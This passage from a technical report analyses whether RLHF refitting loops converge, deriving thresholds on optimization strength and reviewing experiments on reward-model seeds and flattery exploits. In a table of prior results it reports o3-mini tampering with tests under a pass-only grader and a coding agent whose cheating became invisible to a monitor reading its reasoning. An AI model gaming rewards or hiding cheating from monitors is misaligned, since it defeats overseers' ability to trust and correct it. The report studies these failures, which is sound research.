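The averaging argument fails if the same kind of answer becomes best on most prompts at once. Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved bonus θ to answers that end with a claim to have checked every step. The reward lead of this exploit over an ordinary answer is θ plus an amount that varies between prompts. The less that amount varies, the more abruptly overall behaviour changes as θ rises. The next table assumes that the amount is normally distributed and that the policy always picks the answer with the highest reward (argmax). It shows the effect of raising θ by 0.01 across the point where the exploit wins on half the prompts (worked here).

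| Standard deviation of the lead across prompts | Prompts that switch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.005 | 68% |

The spread will be narrow if the exploit works the same way whatever the prompt is about. It may also narrow as the policy improves. When scores have a ceiling and the policy's ordinary answers come close to it on nearly every prompt, those answers score about the same. An exploit that scores slightly higher than one of them then beats almost all of them.

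An average over possible reward models can hide this risk. If every prompt has the same unknown gap, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, the expected slope at λ = 1000 is still 0.80. But the actual slope is almost certainly close to zero, with about a 0.3% chance of exceeding 125. Most refits therefore change no answers and an occasional one changes nearly all of them, whereas with varied prompts each refit changes a few. When the gap is shared, a series of uneventful refits is thus weak evidence about the next one.

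### More options and smaller gaps

A stronger optimizer may also consider more options, which can narrow the gap in reward between the best two. How much the gap narrows depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution.

Economists have solved a version of this problem. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2015) studies markets in which each consumer buys from the firm whose product they like most after subtracting its price. A tiny price change can make a consumer switch firms, yet total demand responds smoothly because tastes vary. This is the same averaging as in the flattery example. Firms can charge a high markup over cost only if few consumers are nearly indifferent between their two favourite products. The markup equals 1 divided by the density, at zero, of the gap between a consumer's two favourites (this report derives the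 link to the gap). We can therefore use the paper's markups to work out how common near-ties are.

| Number of options | Uniform rewards | Gaussian rewards | Exponential rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 3.1 | 1 |

Each entry shows how often the best two options nearly tie, relative to how often they do with ten options. The rewards are independent draws from the named distribution.

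A rough calculation explains the pattern. The best of n draws is usually near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n, and the second best is usually near the level for 2/n. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, these levels are 1/n apart. For an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, they are log 2 apart for any n. A Gaussian falls between the two, with a gap of about 1/√(2 log n) standard deviations.

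*Spacings Around An Order Statistic* (Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang, 2017) describes these gaps in more detail. If rewards are exponential with mean 1, the average gap between the best and second best is 1, however many draws there are. The next gap down averages ½ and the one after that ⅓. With many draws, Gaussian gaps follow the same pattern, but they slowly shrink as the number of draws grows. Even the largest gap in a Gaussian sample approaches zero, a standard result that *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) proves.

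A wider search makes near-ties much more common if rewards have a hard upper limit that many options approach, as when a grader gives marks out of ten and many answers deserve nine or more. If scores follow a roughly Gaussian distribution, going from 10 options to 1,000 only doubles the frequency of near-ties. For distributions with very heavy tails, such as power laws, Gabaix and colleagues find that the gap between the top two options widens as options are added. The policy then has a clear favourite and changes little when the reward model is refitted slightly. This stability isn't necessarily good, since the favourite may be far ahead only because the reward model has badly overrated it.

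These calculations assume that rewards are independent, but samples from a language model are often near-copies with nearly equal scores. The top two answers may therefore be much closer in score than the table suggests, though switching between near-copies barely changes behaviour.

### Switches that matter and switches that don't

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found many changes in agents' preferred actions that seem not to matter. They studied agents that play Atari games by estimating the value of every action and choosing the one with the highest estimate. In a typical run, a single training update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all game states. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates a change that large would take, and their median guess was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about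 5% of states late in training, when the agent's performance was no longer changing.

Small gaps between action values were part of the cause. When Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens these gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions, the switching decreased substantially. They attribute the switching mainly to noisy updates of a deep network in which every update can affect every state, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a small change in reward. Most switches were between actions with different effects, but many different policies can still be worth the same. For example, moving up and then left leads to the same place as moving left and then up.

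Something similar should happen with text. Suppose a language model always picks the highest-scoring next token, and a refit switches 1% of those choices. If the choices are independent, 99% of 500-token answers will change somewhere (calculated here). Most of those answers may still make the same point in slightly different words. A developer who counts changed texts would conclude that behaviour is extremely sensitive, even if almost no answers changed from honest to flattering.

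When the top two options nearly tie, a small reward change can change the strategy only if one is flattering and the other is not. Suppose each option is flattering with probability q, independently of its score and of the other options. Then the share of near-ties that meet this condition is 2q(1 − q), which is about 2% for q = 0.01 and 50% for q = 0.5. In practice the reward model may systematically score flattery higher or lower, which changes this share.

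Swapping one paraphrase for another barely changes the data in W₁ distance, so the reward gap to measure on each prompt is between the best honest answer and the best flattering answer. That gap can be wide even when the top two answers are nearly tied.

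## How strongly can the responder optimize before refitting stops converging?

A softmax policy's sensitivity ε grows at worst in proportion to λ, and refitting converges if ε stays below μ/L. Refitting therefore converges if λ stays below a certain ceiling (derived here).

1. Suppose that moving the reward model's parameters by one unit changes no output's score by more than K. The scores under θ and θ′ then differ by at most K‖θ − θ′‖.
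2. The total variation distance between the two softmax policies is at most λ/2 times that difference.
3. Suppose also that any two data points, each an output with its judgement, lie within a distance D of each other. Then W₁ is at most D times the total variation distance, provided that raters judge the same output in the same way every round.

So ε is at most DKλ/2, and refitting converges if

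λ < 2μ/(DKL).

For the exact RLHF optimum, this means a KL coefficient τ above D·K·L/(2μ). If D and K are 1 and μ/L is ½, the ceiling is λ = 1. With scores in Bradley–Terry units, a policy at that ceiling only reproduces the raters' preferences. A KL coefficient of 0.001 gives a λ a thousand times the ceiling.

Developers can raise the ceiling on optimization strength by penalizing the reward model's parameters more strongly. This increases μ, and doubling μ doubles the ceiling. Taking half of the comparisons from a fixed pool of old answers also doubles it. Halving every score does too, but only because it amounts to optimizing half as hard. As before, K has to cover every output, however rare.

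### A loop with two answers

A small example shows what happens above the ceiling (all calculations for it are worked here). Let q be the share of answers in one round that use an exploit, such as flattery. The more of it raters see, the more the next fit marks it down, so suppose the next reward model gives the exploit a lead of c − kq over the honest answer. Here c is the lead after a round in which the policy never used the exploit, and k is how much the lead falls if the policy used it every time. In the next round, a softmax policy uses the exploit with probability

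1/(1 + exp(−λ(c − kq))).

The slope of this function is −λkp(1 − p), where p is the new share, so it is never steeper than λk/4. If λ is below 4/k, every round brings any two starting points closer together, so the loop converges.

With c = 0.5 and k = 1, the fixed point is q = 0.5 for every λ, and the slope there is −λ/4. Both loops in the table start at q = 0.4.

| Round | Share using the exploit, λ = 2 | Share using the exploit, λ = 8 |
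|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 0.494 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.977 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.022 |

At λ = 2 the slope is −0.5, so each round overshoots the fixed point by about half as much as the one before. At λ = 8 the slope is −2, and the overshoot nearly doubles each round at first. It stops growing only because a share must stay between 0 and 1, and the loop settles into alternating between about 0.98 and 0.02. At λ = 4, on the boundary, the loop still converges, but after 100 rounds its distance from the fixed point has only fallen by about half.

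In this loop, k corresponds to L/μ because it measures how far a change in the data moves the next fit. If the whole lead goes into the exploit's score, K = 1 and the general ceiling is λ < 2/k. But adding a constant to every score leaves a softmax policy unchanged, so the same policy results if half the lead is added to the exploit's score and the other half is subtracted from the honest answer's. Then K = ½, and the general ceiling gives the correct limit, λ < 4/k.

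### Refitting leads to ties

Refitting can produce near-ties systematically, whereas the previous section treated them as accidents whose frequency depends on how reward gaps happen to vary. When the exploit scores higher than the alternative, a strong optimizer uses it, raters see it, and its advantage shrinks. When it scores lower, the policy avoids it, the evidence against it dwindles, and its score recovers. If c lies between 0 and k, these two effects balance only near a tie.

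At the fixed point the lead equals log(q/(1 − q))/λ, so it shrinks towards zero as λ grows, while q approaches c/k. For c = 0.3 and k = 1:

| λ | Share at the fixed point | Exploit's lead there | Slope of the loop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.460 | −0.160 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.358 | −0.058 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 0.308 | −0.008 | −21 |
| 1000 | 0.301 | −0.0008 | −210 |

A policy with λ = 100 hardly responds to a small refit when one option has a clear lead. It is most sensitive when the options are tied, and the fixed point of this loop is almost exactly at a tie. The policy doesn't settle there, because the slope is steeper than −1 and any deviation from the fixed point grows, but it crosses the tie in every round. With c = 0.5 and λ = 8, the exploit's lead swings between about 0.48 and −0.48.

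Differences between prompts can still prevent cycling, which is most likely when an exploit works equally well on every prompt. Suppose one bonus θ covers all prompts, and the exploit's lead on each prompt is θ plus a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Even under an argmax policy, the share q of prompts on which the policy uses the exploit rises with θ at a rate of at most 0.4/s. If each refit sets θ to c − kq, the loop converges whenever s is above 0.4k. With c = 0.5, k = 1 and s = 0.5, the slope at the fixed point is −0.8, so the loop converges. If s is 0.05 instead, the slope is −8, and the policy alternates between using the exploit on almost every prompt and on almost none.

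### Strong optimization without cycling

If c is above k, the exploit keeps its lead even after a round in which the policy used only the exploit, so a strong optimizer uses it nearly always. This puts q close to 1, where the slope λkq(1 − q) shrinks almost exponentially as λ grows, and the loop converges. If c is below 0, the exploit never leads, so a strong optimizer almost never uses it. That puts q close to 0, where the slope shrinks in the same way and the loop also converges.

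When c is above about 1.1k, the loop converges at every λ, although convergence is guaranteed only for λ up to 4/k. When c is just above k, the loop cycles for a range of λ. For example, with c = 1.05 and k = 1, it converges for λ below about 7, cycles between about 7 and 61, and converges again above that. At λ = 20 the share alternates between 0.74 and 0.998, and at λ = 100 it settles at 0.996.

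So the loop may stop changing because the raters' corrections are too weak to stop the exploit. If the reward model stays the same from round to round, a developer can't tell from that alone whether c is above k or below 0.

### An exact threshold for many options

Economists and game theorists have long studied loops like the two-answer one, in which softmax choices depend on scores that in turn depend on the choices. In *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, Wang (2026) analyzes the case where the scores are b + Wx, where x lists each option's share, b lists the fixed part of each score, and the matrix W holds the effect of each option's share on each option's score.

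Convergence depends on only part of W. Shares always sum to 1, so their total can't change, and shifting all scores equally has no effect on a softmax policy. Wang therefore removes from W the response to changes in the total and any equal shift in scores, and defines the strength of the interaction as the largest factor by which the remaining matrix can stretch a change in shares. If λ times this strength is below 2, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated responses converge to it from any start. The standard condition required λ times the strength of the full W to be below 1. Part of the improvement comes from correcting the softmax constant from λ to λ/2.

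In the two-answer loop, the full W has strength k and the reduced W has strength k/2 (calculated here). The old condition therefore guarantees convergence for λ below 1/k, and the new one for λ below 4/k. When c is half of k, cycling starts at exactly λ = 4/k.

Wang uses an example of the opposite kind, where an option gains as its share grows, to show that no general constant can be larger than 2. Up to λ = 2, an even split is the only fixed point. Above 2 there are two more, and the starting point determines where the system ends up. At λ = 3, one option takes 93% and the other 7% (calculated here). A refitting loop might behave like this if raters came to like flattery more as they saw more of it. Stronger optimization would then lock in whichever answer was ahead early on, without any cycling to alert the developers.

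Refitting can fail to converge even when there is only one fixed point. For symmetric W, Wang proves that the fixed point is unique at every λ if shares only push scores in a self-correcting direction. The two-answer loop meets this condition, but above the threshold it alternates around its fixed point for ever.

The theorem also extends to several groups that each make their own softmax choice. If many equally common kinds of prompt share one bonus, and the correction depends on the exploit's average share, the threshold stays at 4/k however many kinds there are (worked here). This threshold does not account for the differences between prompts that can let even an argmax policy settle.

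### Changing only part of the behaviour

The alternation depends on replacing all the behaviour at once. *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (Gavin, Cao and Paarporn, 2024) studies two-strategy games in which members of a large population revise their choices gradually, in continuous time. Its classes of game match the cases above. When c is between 0 and k, the game is one of anti-coordination, where each strategy pays best when few others use it. When c is above k or below 0, one strategy is always better. In all these cases, Gavin and colleagues find a single fixed point at every λ, and their simulations indicate that it is always stable.

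Developers could imitate this by serving the new policy to only a fraction a of users each round and leaving the rest with the existing mixture. In the loop with c = 0.5 and k = 1, the slope at the fixed point becomes 1 − a(1 + λ/4), which lies between −1 and 1 if a is below 2/(1 + λ/4) (calculated here). At λ = 8, replacing half the behaviour each round is enough for convergence, and the share moves from 0.4 to 0.545, then 0.478, then 0.511. At λ = 100, a must be below about 7.7%.

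Gradual adjustment may not converge if something else in the loop also changes slowly. *The madness of people* (Paarporn, 2023) models softmax agents that choose between preserving and depleting a shared resource, whose state affects the reward for each choice. In the worked example, agents exhaust the resource when their choices are close to random (λ below 0.37). Above that, they can sustain it at a steady level, which becomes unstable at λ = 5.7 and gives way to cycles. The cycles grow until about λ = 7.8, beyond which the resource collapses again. The agents adjust gradually throughout, so the instability comes from the delay between their choices and the effect on the resource. Raters whose standards drift with what they have recently seen could add a similar delay to a refitting loop.

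### Crowds of optimizing agents

The same problem arises in a more general setting, in mean-field games. A mean-field game describes a huge number of identical agents, each of whom responds only to the overall distribution of the others. The standard way to solve one is to guess the distribution, compute the best policy against it, find the distribution this policy produces, and repeat. This is a refitting loop with the population's distribution in place of the reward model.

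Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a game in which agents go left or right and are penalized in proportion to how many chose the same side. The only equilibrium is an even split. From any other start, exact best responses alternate forever between sending everyone left and sending everyone right. They prove that in finite games of this kind, if the rule for choosing policies can return only finitely many of them, as argmax does, then the map from one distribution to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz. This is because the chosen policy can only stay the same or jump as the distribution changes continuously.

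A softmax policy restores the convergence guarantee if its temperature is high enough. In a left–right test problem, the theorem requires a temperature above 1 (an inverse temperature λ below 1), but the iteration converged at temperatures as low as 0.7 (λ of about 1.4). In an epidemic model, lowering the temperature gradually slowed convergence until the iteration fell into a cycle.

Cui and Koeppl point out that a step that fails to shrink distances may still converge, so conditions like theirs are sufficient but not necessary. In some cases their threshold is also much stricter than it needs to be. It contains the factor n(n − 1), where n is the number of actions, and the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest probability under the reference policy. With two actions and a reference policy that takes one of them 1% of the time, the squared ratio alone multiplies the required temperature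 by about 9,800 (calculated here). The softmax bound behind the ceiling at the start of this section depends on neither quantity, so much of this strictness comes from the method of proof.

A high temperature can also make the solution poor. In a taxi-dispatch problem, the policy swung between two modes, and no temperature gave both convergence and good performance. This was because most situations required one specific action and the uniform reference policy did very badly. Updating the reference policy can help. In the epidemic model, Cui and Koeppl repeatedly replaced the reference with the newest policy while raising the temperature, which cut the amount an agent could gain by deviating to about 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the best fixed temperature with a uniform reference.

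Temperature cannot compensate for an environment that itself reacts too strongly. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, study agents who maximize their long-run average reward in a world whose transition probabilities depend on the population. Their guarantee has two requirements:

- The transition probabilities must change slowly enough with the state, the action and the population. Their Lipschitz constant has to be below the share of probability that all transitions have in common, whatever the agents do.
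- The temperature must exceed a threshold that rises without limit as that constant approaches that share.

If the common share is 0.5 and the rewards have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the required temperature is 0.6 when the transitions have a constant of 0.1 and 14.4 when they have a constant of 0.4. When the transition constant reaches 0.5, no temperature is high enough (calculated here from their formula). The ceiling on λ derived above has a similar limitation because it assumes that raters judge the same answer the same way every round. If their judgements shift with the policy, the data still respond somewhat to θ even when the policy barely changes.

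### A learner that changes its own environment

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) adapt the theory of refitting loops to a learner whose policy alters the rewards and transitions of the MDP it acts in. The learner repeatedly finds the best policy for the current environment and deploys it, which changes the environment. To make this loop converge, they subtract from the return a penalty proportional to the squared size of the occupancy measure. The penalty makes the objective strongly concave, so the best response changes smoothly with the environment.

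Their theorem guarantees convergence if the weight on the penalty is large enough compared with the environment's sensitivity. The required weight can be very large. For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and transitions that never change, the weight must be about 76,000 (calculated here).

The same paper also runs the loop on a grid where a learner steers towards a goal and followers can override its moves by giving up some reward. The followers respond to the learner's policy with a softmax policy. With a penalty weight of 1, the loop failed to converge when the followers' λ was 200. With λ at 10, it converged only if the penalty was large enough, and larger penalties made it converge faster. Both findings match the condition ε < μ/L, since a higher follower λ raises ε and a larger learner penalty raises μ.

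These papers all treat the optimizer's temperature or regularization strength as set from outside. The optimizer may instead become sharper by itself until it reaches the threshold.

### When λ rises with experience

In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2025) argues that people who play a game repeatedly choose more precisely as they learn the payoff of each choice, but only while the other players' behaviour is stable. Once everyone's choices start to cycle, past payoffs become a poor guide to the next round, and precision stops rising. In the model, the precision parameter λ starts at 0 and rises in small steps while the repeated softmax responses stay stable. The barrier to learning is the value of λ at which they become unstable.

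One of Compte's examples is a version of the centipede game. Two players each choose a time from 1 to 100 at which to leave, and a pot grows by one unit per period. Whoever leaves first takes 70% of the pot and the other gets 30%. Each player wants to leave just before the other, which pushes both towards leaving early. But if both leave early, the pot is so small that early and late departures pay almost the same. Imprecise players then choose a wide range of later times, which makes waiting worthwhile again.

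| λ | What repeated responses do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | Converge; at 0.3 the best time to leave is 42 |
| 0.31 to 29.9 | Cycle; at 10 the best time falls from 60 to 3 and then jumps back to 60 |
| 30 and above | Converge; the best time to leave is 2 |

When players' precision grows gradually, it stops at 0.3 and never reaches the stable region above 30. The two-answer loop with c = 1.05 has a similar barrier between λ = 7 and λ = 61.

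The barrier can appear abruptly when a payoff changes slightly. Compte also analyses a game with four actions, three of which beat each other in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors. The fourth is the equilibrium choice and pays 1 to each player if both take it. If one of the other actions pays 0.49 against the fourth, precision can rise without limit and everyone ends up choosing the fourth. At 0.5, precision stops rising at λ = 3.02, where the fourth action is chosen only 43% of the time. At 0.9, the barrier runs from λ = 2.42 to 29, and the fourth action's share at the lower end is 30%.

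If RLHF worked like this, λ would limit itself and refitting would stay near the point where it stops converging. But Compte's players estimate payoffs across rounds, while a training run optimizes against a reward model that stays fixed until the run ends. The policy can therefore become as precise as the available compute allows, even if the reward model will change sharply in the next round. Something else would have to limit λ. Developers might train more cautiously after seeing behaviour swing from one round to the next, or the policy might learn from live feedback, where the scores change while it is still adjusting to them.

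### Stability without a Lipschitz condition

All the guarantees so far require behaviour to change continuously, and an argmax policy violates that condition. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a form of stability for any distribution map, including a discontinuous one, by changing both how models are refitted and what "stable" means.

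The changed definition of stability allows a mixture of models. Suppose that after T rounds, we pick a model at random from θ₁ to θ_T each time we need one. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture across all the data the mixture produces. A single stable model is the special case where every θ is the same.

The refitting has to be a no-regret algorithm. Regret here concerns the fit of the reward model and has nothing to do with the reward a policy loses. It is the total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm makes the average per round go to zero. The proof is short:

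1. The mixture's expected loss, compared with that of any fixed model, is an average over the T rounds.
2. On the data that actually came in, the no-regret property keeps this average small.
3. The difference between the actual data and what each model would produce on average is random noise. Each round's data come from the model already deployed, so the noise has mean zero and cancels in expectation.

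No step compares the data under two nearby values of θ, so the map may jump.

If the loss is strongly convex, refitting on all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm, and the mixture then comes within order (log T)/T of exact stability. Refitting on only the newest data is not a no-regret algorithm. In the toy model from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once θ reaches ½. Refitting on the newest outcome makes θ alternate between 0 and 1 forever, but refitting on the average of all outcomes, starting from 0, gives 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7, and so on, which approaches ½.

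The outcomes never stop switching between 0 and 1, because θ approaches the exact point where they jump. If θ stands for the exploit's share of all past answers, the toy model behaves like the two-answer loop with c = 0.5, k = 1 and an argmax policy. Pooling the data makes the reward model converge to the tie, but the policy still switches between flattering every user in one round and flattering none in the next.

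A softmax policy does better under pooling. Each new round's share of the data, and so its influence, shrinks as 1/t, much like rolling out each update to a smaller share of users. In the loop with c = 0.5 and k = 1, this share falls below 2/(1 + λ/4) after about 13 rounds at λ = 100 and 125 rounds at λ = 1000 (calculated here). The overshooting then dies down, and the behaviour converges along with the reward model. With pooled data, the loop therefore settles at any finite λ, but takes more rounds when λ is larger. The drawback is that most of the data come from policies no longer in use.

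Farina and Perdomo remove two other restrictions. Their result covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, as happens when developers continue training from the last policy instead of starting over. It also covers losses that are convex but not strongly convex, such as the log loss used for pairwise comparisons, though the guaranteed rates depend on the algorithm.

A result this general has to allow mixtures, because the toy model has no single stable θ. Farina and Perdomo, citing Anagnostides and colleagues, report that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete even for a Lipschitz map with εL/μ above 1. That makes it about as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in general, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

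A stable mixture can still perform badly. Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss on the data it produces. Their guarantees for particular algorithms also assume that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is generally not true of neural reward models.

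## Do trained language models change abruptly when their rewards change slightly?

One could test this by training the same model twice with slightly different rewards and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Repeating the comparison at several values of the KL coefficient τ would show whether stronger optimization makes the change larger, and repeating every run with a new random seed would show how much of the change is noise. Each of the experiments below does only part of this.

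### Xu's perturbation experiment

Xu, who proved that an exact optimizer's policy can jump at a tie, also looked for such jumps in a large model. Xu started with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters that handles images and text, and trained it on three kinds of prompt (safety, human values and general), with a separate reward model for each.

Model-1 and Model-2 were trained on the same data in the same proportions, and only the safety reward model was slightly modified between them. Xu reports significant and widespread differences between the two on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data. Model-3 also performed very differently from Model-1. It had the same reward models, but its training data lacked about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

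Xu calls the modification to the reward slight but doesn't give its size, and plots the benchmark scores without quantifying the overall shift, so readers can't calculate how much behaviour changed relative to the reward. The size matters because the KL coefficient was only 0.001, which makes the optimal policy sensitive to tiny differences in reward. A modification that changed rewards by 0.05 might look slight to a developer, but it would be 50 times the coefficient. Xu used the same coefficient for all three models, so the experiment can't show whether weaker optimization would have made the differences smaller.

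Noise is another possible explanation, since Xu describes no repeat runs and acknowledges that random sampling during training makes policies vary from run to run. Xu also acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical validation. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows that single runs can be misleading. It compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three training runs for each, and measures how strongly the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning.

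| Run | Accuracy reward | Faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

On average, the faithfulness reward did better, at 0.084 to 0.029. But if an experimenter had run each reward only once, the accuracy reward would have done better in two of the nine possible pairs and tied in one (this report's count). The differences Xu reports may well be real, but another run with exactly Model-1's settings would have shown how much of them could be noise.

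### Older results that Xu reinterprets

Xu also argues that the theory explains several results from other groups. The table follows Xu's account of them.

| Training | Difference in reward | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks | One grader checks only whether tests pass; the other also penalizes tampering with the tests | Attempts to cheat reach nearly 80% with the first grader; the model stays honest with the second |
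| A coding agent whose reasoning a monitor reads | A new penalty applies when the monitor detects cheating | The agent solves more tasks honestly, but the monitor goes from catching almost all of its cheating to almost none |
| Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics | Training rewards correct answers only; the comparison is the model before this training | Correct answers rise from 13.6% to 28.4%; answers that obey every instruction fall from 16.0% to 10.5% |
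| RLHF with human ratings | Training uses a learned reward model; the comparison is the model before RLHF | Performance rises by 9.4 points in the eyes of human raters and falls by 1.8 in fact |
| A multimodal model on several tasks | Developers remove one dataset or change the mixture | Performance shifts by large and uneven amounts across the tests |

None of these results involves a reward change that anyone has shown to be small. The two o3-mini graders score the behaviour in question differently. The mathematics and RLHF results each compare a model before and after training on a single reward function. They do support a separate part of Xu's theory, that optimization sacrifices whatever the reward leaves out.

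Xu concedes that the size of the monitor penalty is unknown, but argues that the direction of a change matters more than its size. That is true of an exact optimizer at a tie, but the example is supposed to reveal a tie, so the argument can't assume one. Xu is more cautious about the data mixtures, from experiments by Liang and colleagues. Changing the mixture is a significant intervention, and nobody knows how large a change in reward it amounts to, so Xu calls the result only suggestive evidence.

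Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to control the length of its reasoning. They put a target length in each prompt and gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for every token by which it missed the target. The model learned to match the requested lengths and outperformed a baseline with a hard token limit. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker that shifts the model to a better policy.

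The result doesn't show a small change in reward causing a jump, because the length penalty adds up over many tokens. The penalty is 0.0003 for each token by which an answer misses the target length, so a miss of 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and a miss of 3,333 tokens cancels the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A softmax policy can respond to penalties of this size even when no answers are tied in reward. At λ = 10, a miss of 1,000 tokens makes an answer about 20 times less likely than an equally correct answer of the right length (calculated here).

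A better test would use a much smaller penalty, such as 0.001 for missing the target length by 1,000 tokens. An exact optimizer would still hit the target every time, because correct answers would differ in reward only by the penalty. A softmax policy with λ = 10 would hardly react, since a 1,000-token miss would make an answer only 1% less likely. GRPO might behave more like the exact optimizer, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty when all the answers in a group are correct.

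### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

Refitting a reward model with a new random seed is a small change. The seed determines the model's initial parameters, which data it sees and in what order. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how this change affects a policy's behaviour. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate on new data similar to their training data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summarizing Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

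Eisenstein and colleagues then had pairs of these reward models rank the same n summaries, as in best-of-n sampling, and counted how often both put the same summary first.

| Summaries, n | Same first choice, different pretraining seeds | Same first choice, different fine-tuning seeds only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

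So changing the seed alters more choices when there are more summaries to choose from. Agreement was no higher among larger reward models. With 64 summaries and different pretraining seeds, it was 30% for the smallest size and 26% for the two larger sizes.

However, changing the pretraining seed changes the reward function substantially. The summary that one reward model scores highest out of 64 is 2.21 points above an average summary on that model's scores, but only 1.68 points above, or 76% as much, on the scores of a model with a different pretraining seed. The share is also 76% when the summary is the better of two. If the two models' scores for a prompt are jointly normal and equally spread, this share equals the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.76 implies that the models should agree on the better of two summaries 78% of the time, which is what Eisenstein and colleagues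 found. It also implies that the differences between the two models' scores have a standard deviation about 70% as large as that of either model's scores for one prompt. For models that share a pretraining seed, the figure is about 47%. These calculations are this report's own, based on the published scores.

So two reward models can have the same accuracy but be very different reward functions. Shang and colleagues also found that accuracy was a poor guide to how much a reward model improved a language model. They trained four language models against 13 reward models, with three runs for each pair. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they used accuracy measures designed to ignore harmless errors.

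Changing the reward model often changes which summary ranks first, but it loses much less reward than those changes suggest. With 64 summaries to choose from, the first choice changes 74% of the time, while letting the other model choose loses 0.53 points of a possible gain of 2.21. Some of the changed choices are probably between near-paraphrases, but the agreement figures don't distinguish these from larger changes.

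Eisenstein and colleagues also varied optimization strength in RLHF. They trained policies at five values of τ, using either a single reward model or the average score of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. A larger reward model, not used in training, then scored the summaries.

| KL coefficient, τ | Score with a single reward model | Score with the average of five | Difference |
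|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.37 | 0.64 |

Switching between the same two rewards makes no visible difference under weak optimization but a considerable difference under strong optimization, as the theory predicts. The difference does not grow in proportion to λ, since reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies λ by ten but the difference by only about 3.6. These are average scores, which don't reflect changes in behaviour that leave quality the same.

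Part of the growth may come from differences between the reward models. As RLHF proceeded, their rankings of the policy's answers became less similar, and similarity fell most when τ was low. Strong optimization therefore led the policy to produce answers on which the reward models differed more, so the effective change in reward grew with λ.

In a few cases the change in behaviour was easy to see. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy for helpfulness, about half of its answers came to contain lists with three of the five reward models, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. How often a policy writes lists may depend partly on the reward model's seed, although noise in training the policy could also contribute. Changing the reward model does little to a habit that all the models reward by mistake. Summaries, for example, grew substantially longer with all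 five reward models, and doubled in length when the policy trained on their average.

Later work has used disagreement between seeds to decide where to constrain a policy more tightly. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, and got widely varying scores for the same correct answer about who created Superman. They strengthen the KL penalty for answers whose scores are uncertain, which amounts to using a lower λ where a refit is most likely to change the score. In a toy problem with three options, 39% of the time optimizing against noisy reward estimates did worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for their method. For each pairing of language model and reward, they also trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with their version, and the quality of the policies varied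 less with their version.

Combining reward models trained with different seeds does not reliably solve the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging several reward models usually produced better policies than using one. But in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained on three reward models combined in a different way won only 5.9% of comparisons on the same kind of summarization task. The paper's own method, which uses one reward model and suppresses updates where that model is unreliable, won 60%.

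### Changing a reward in steps

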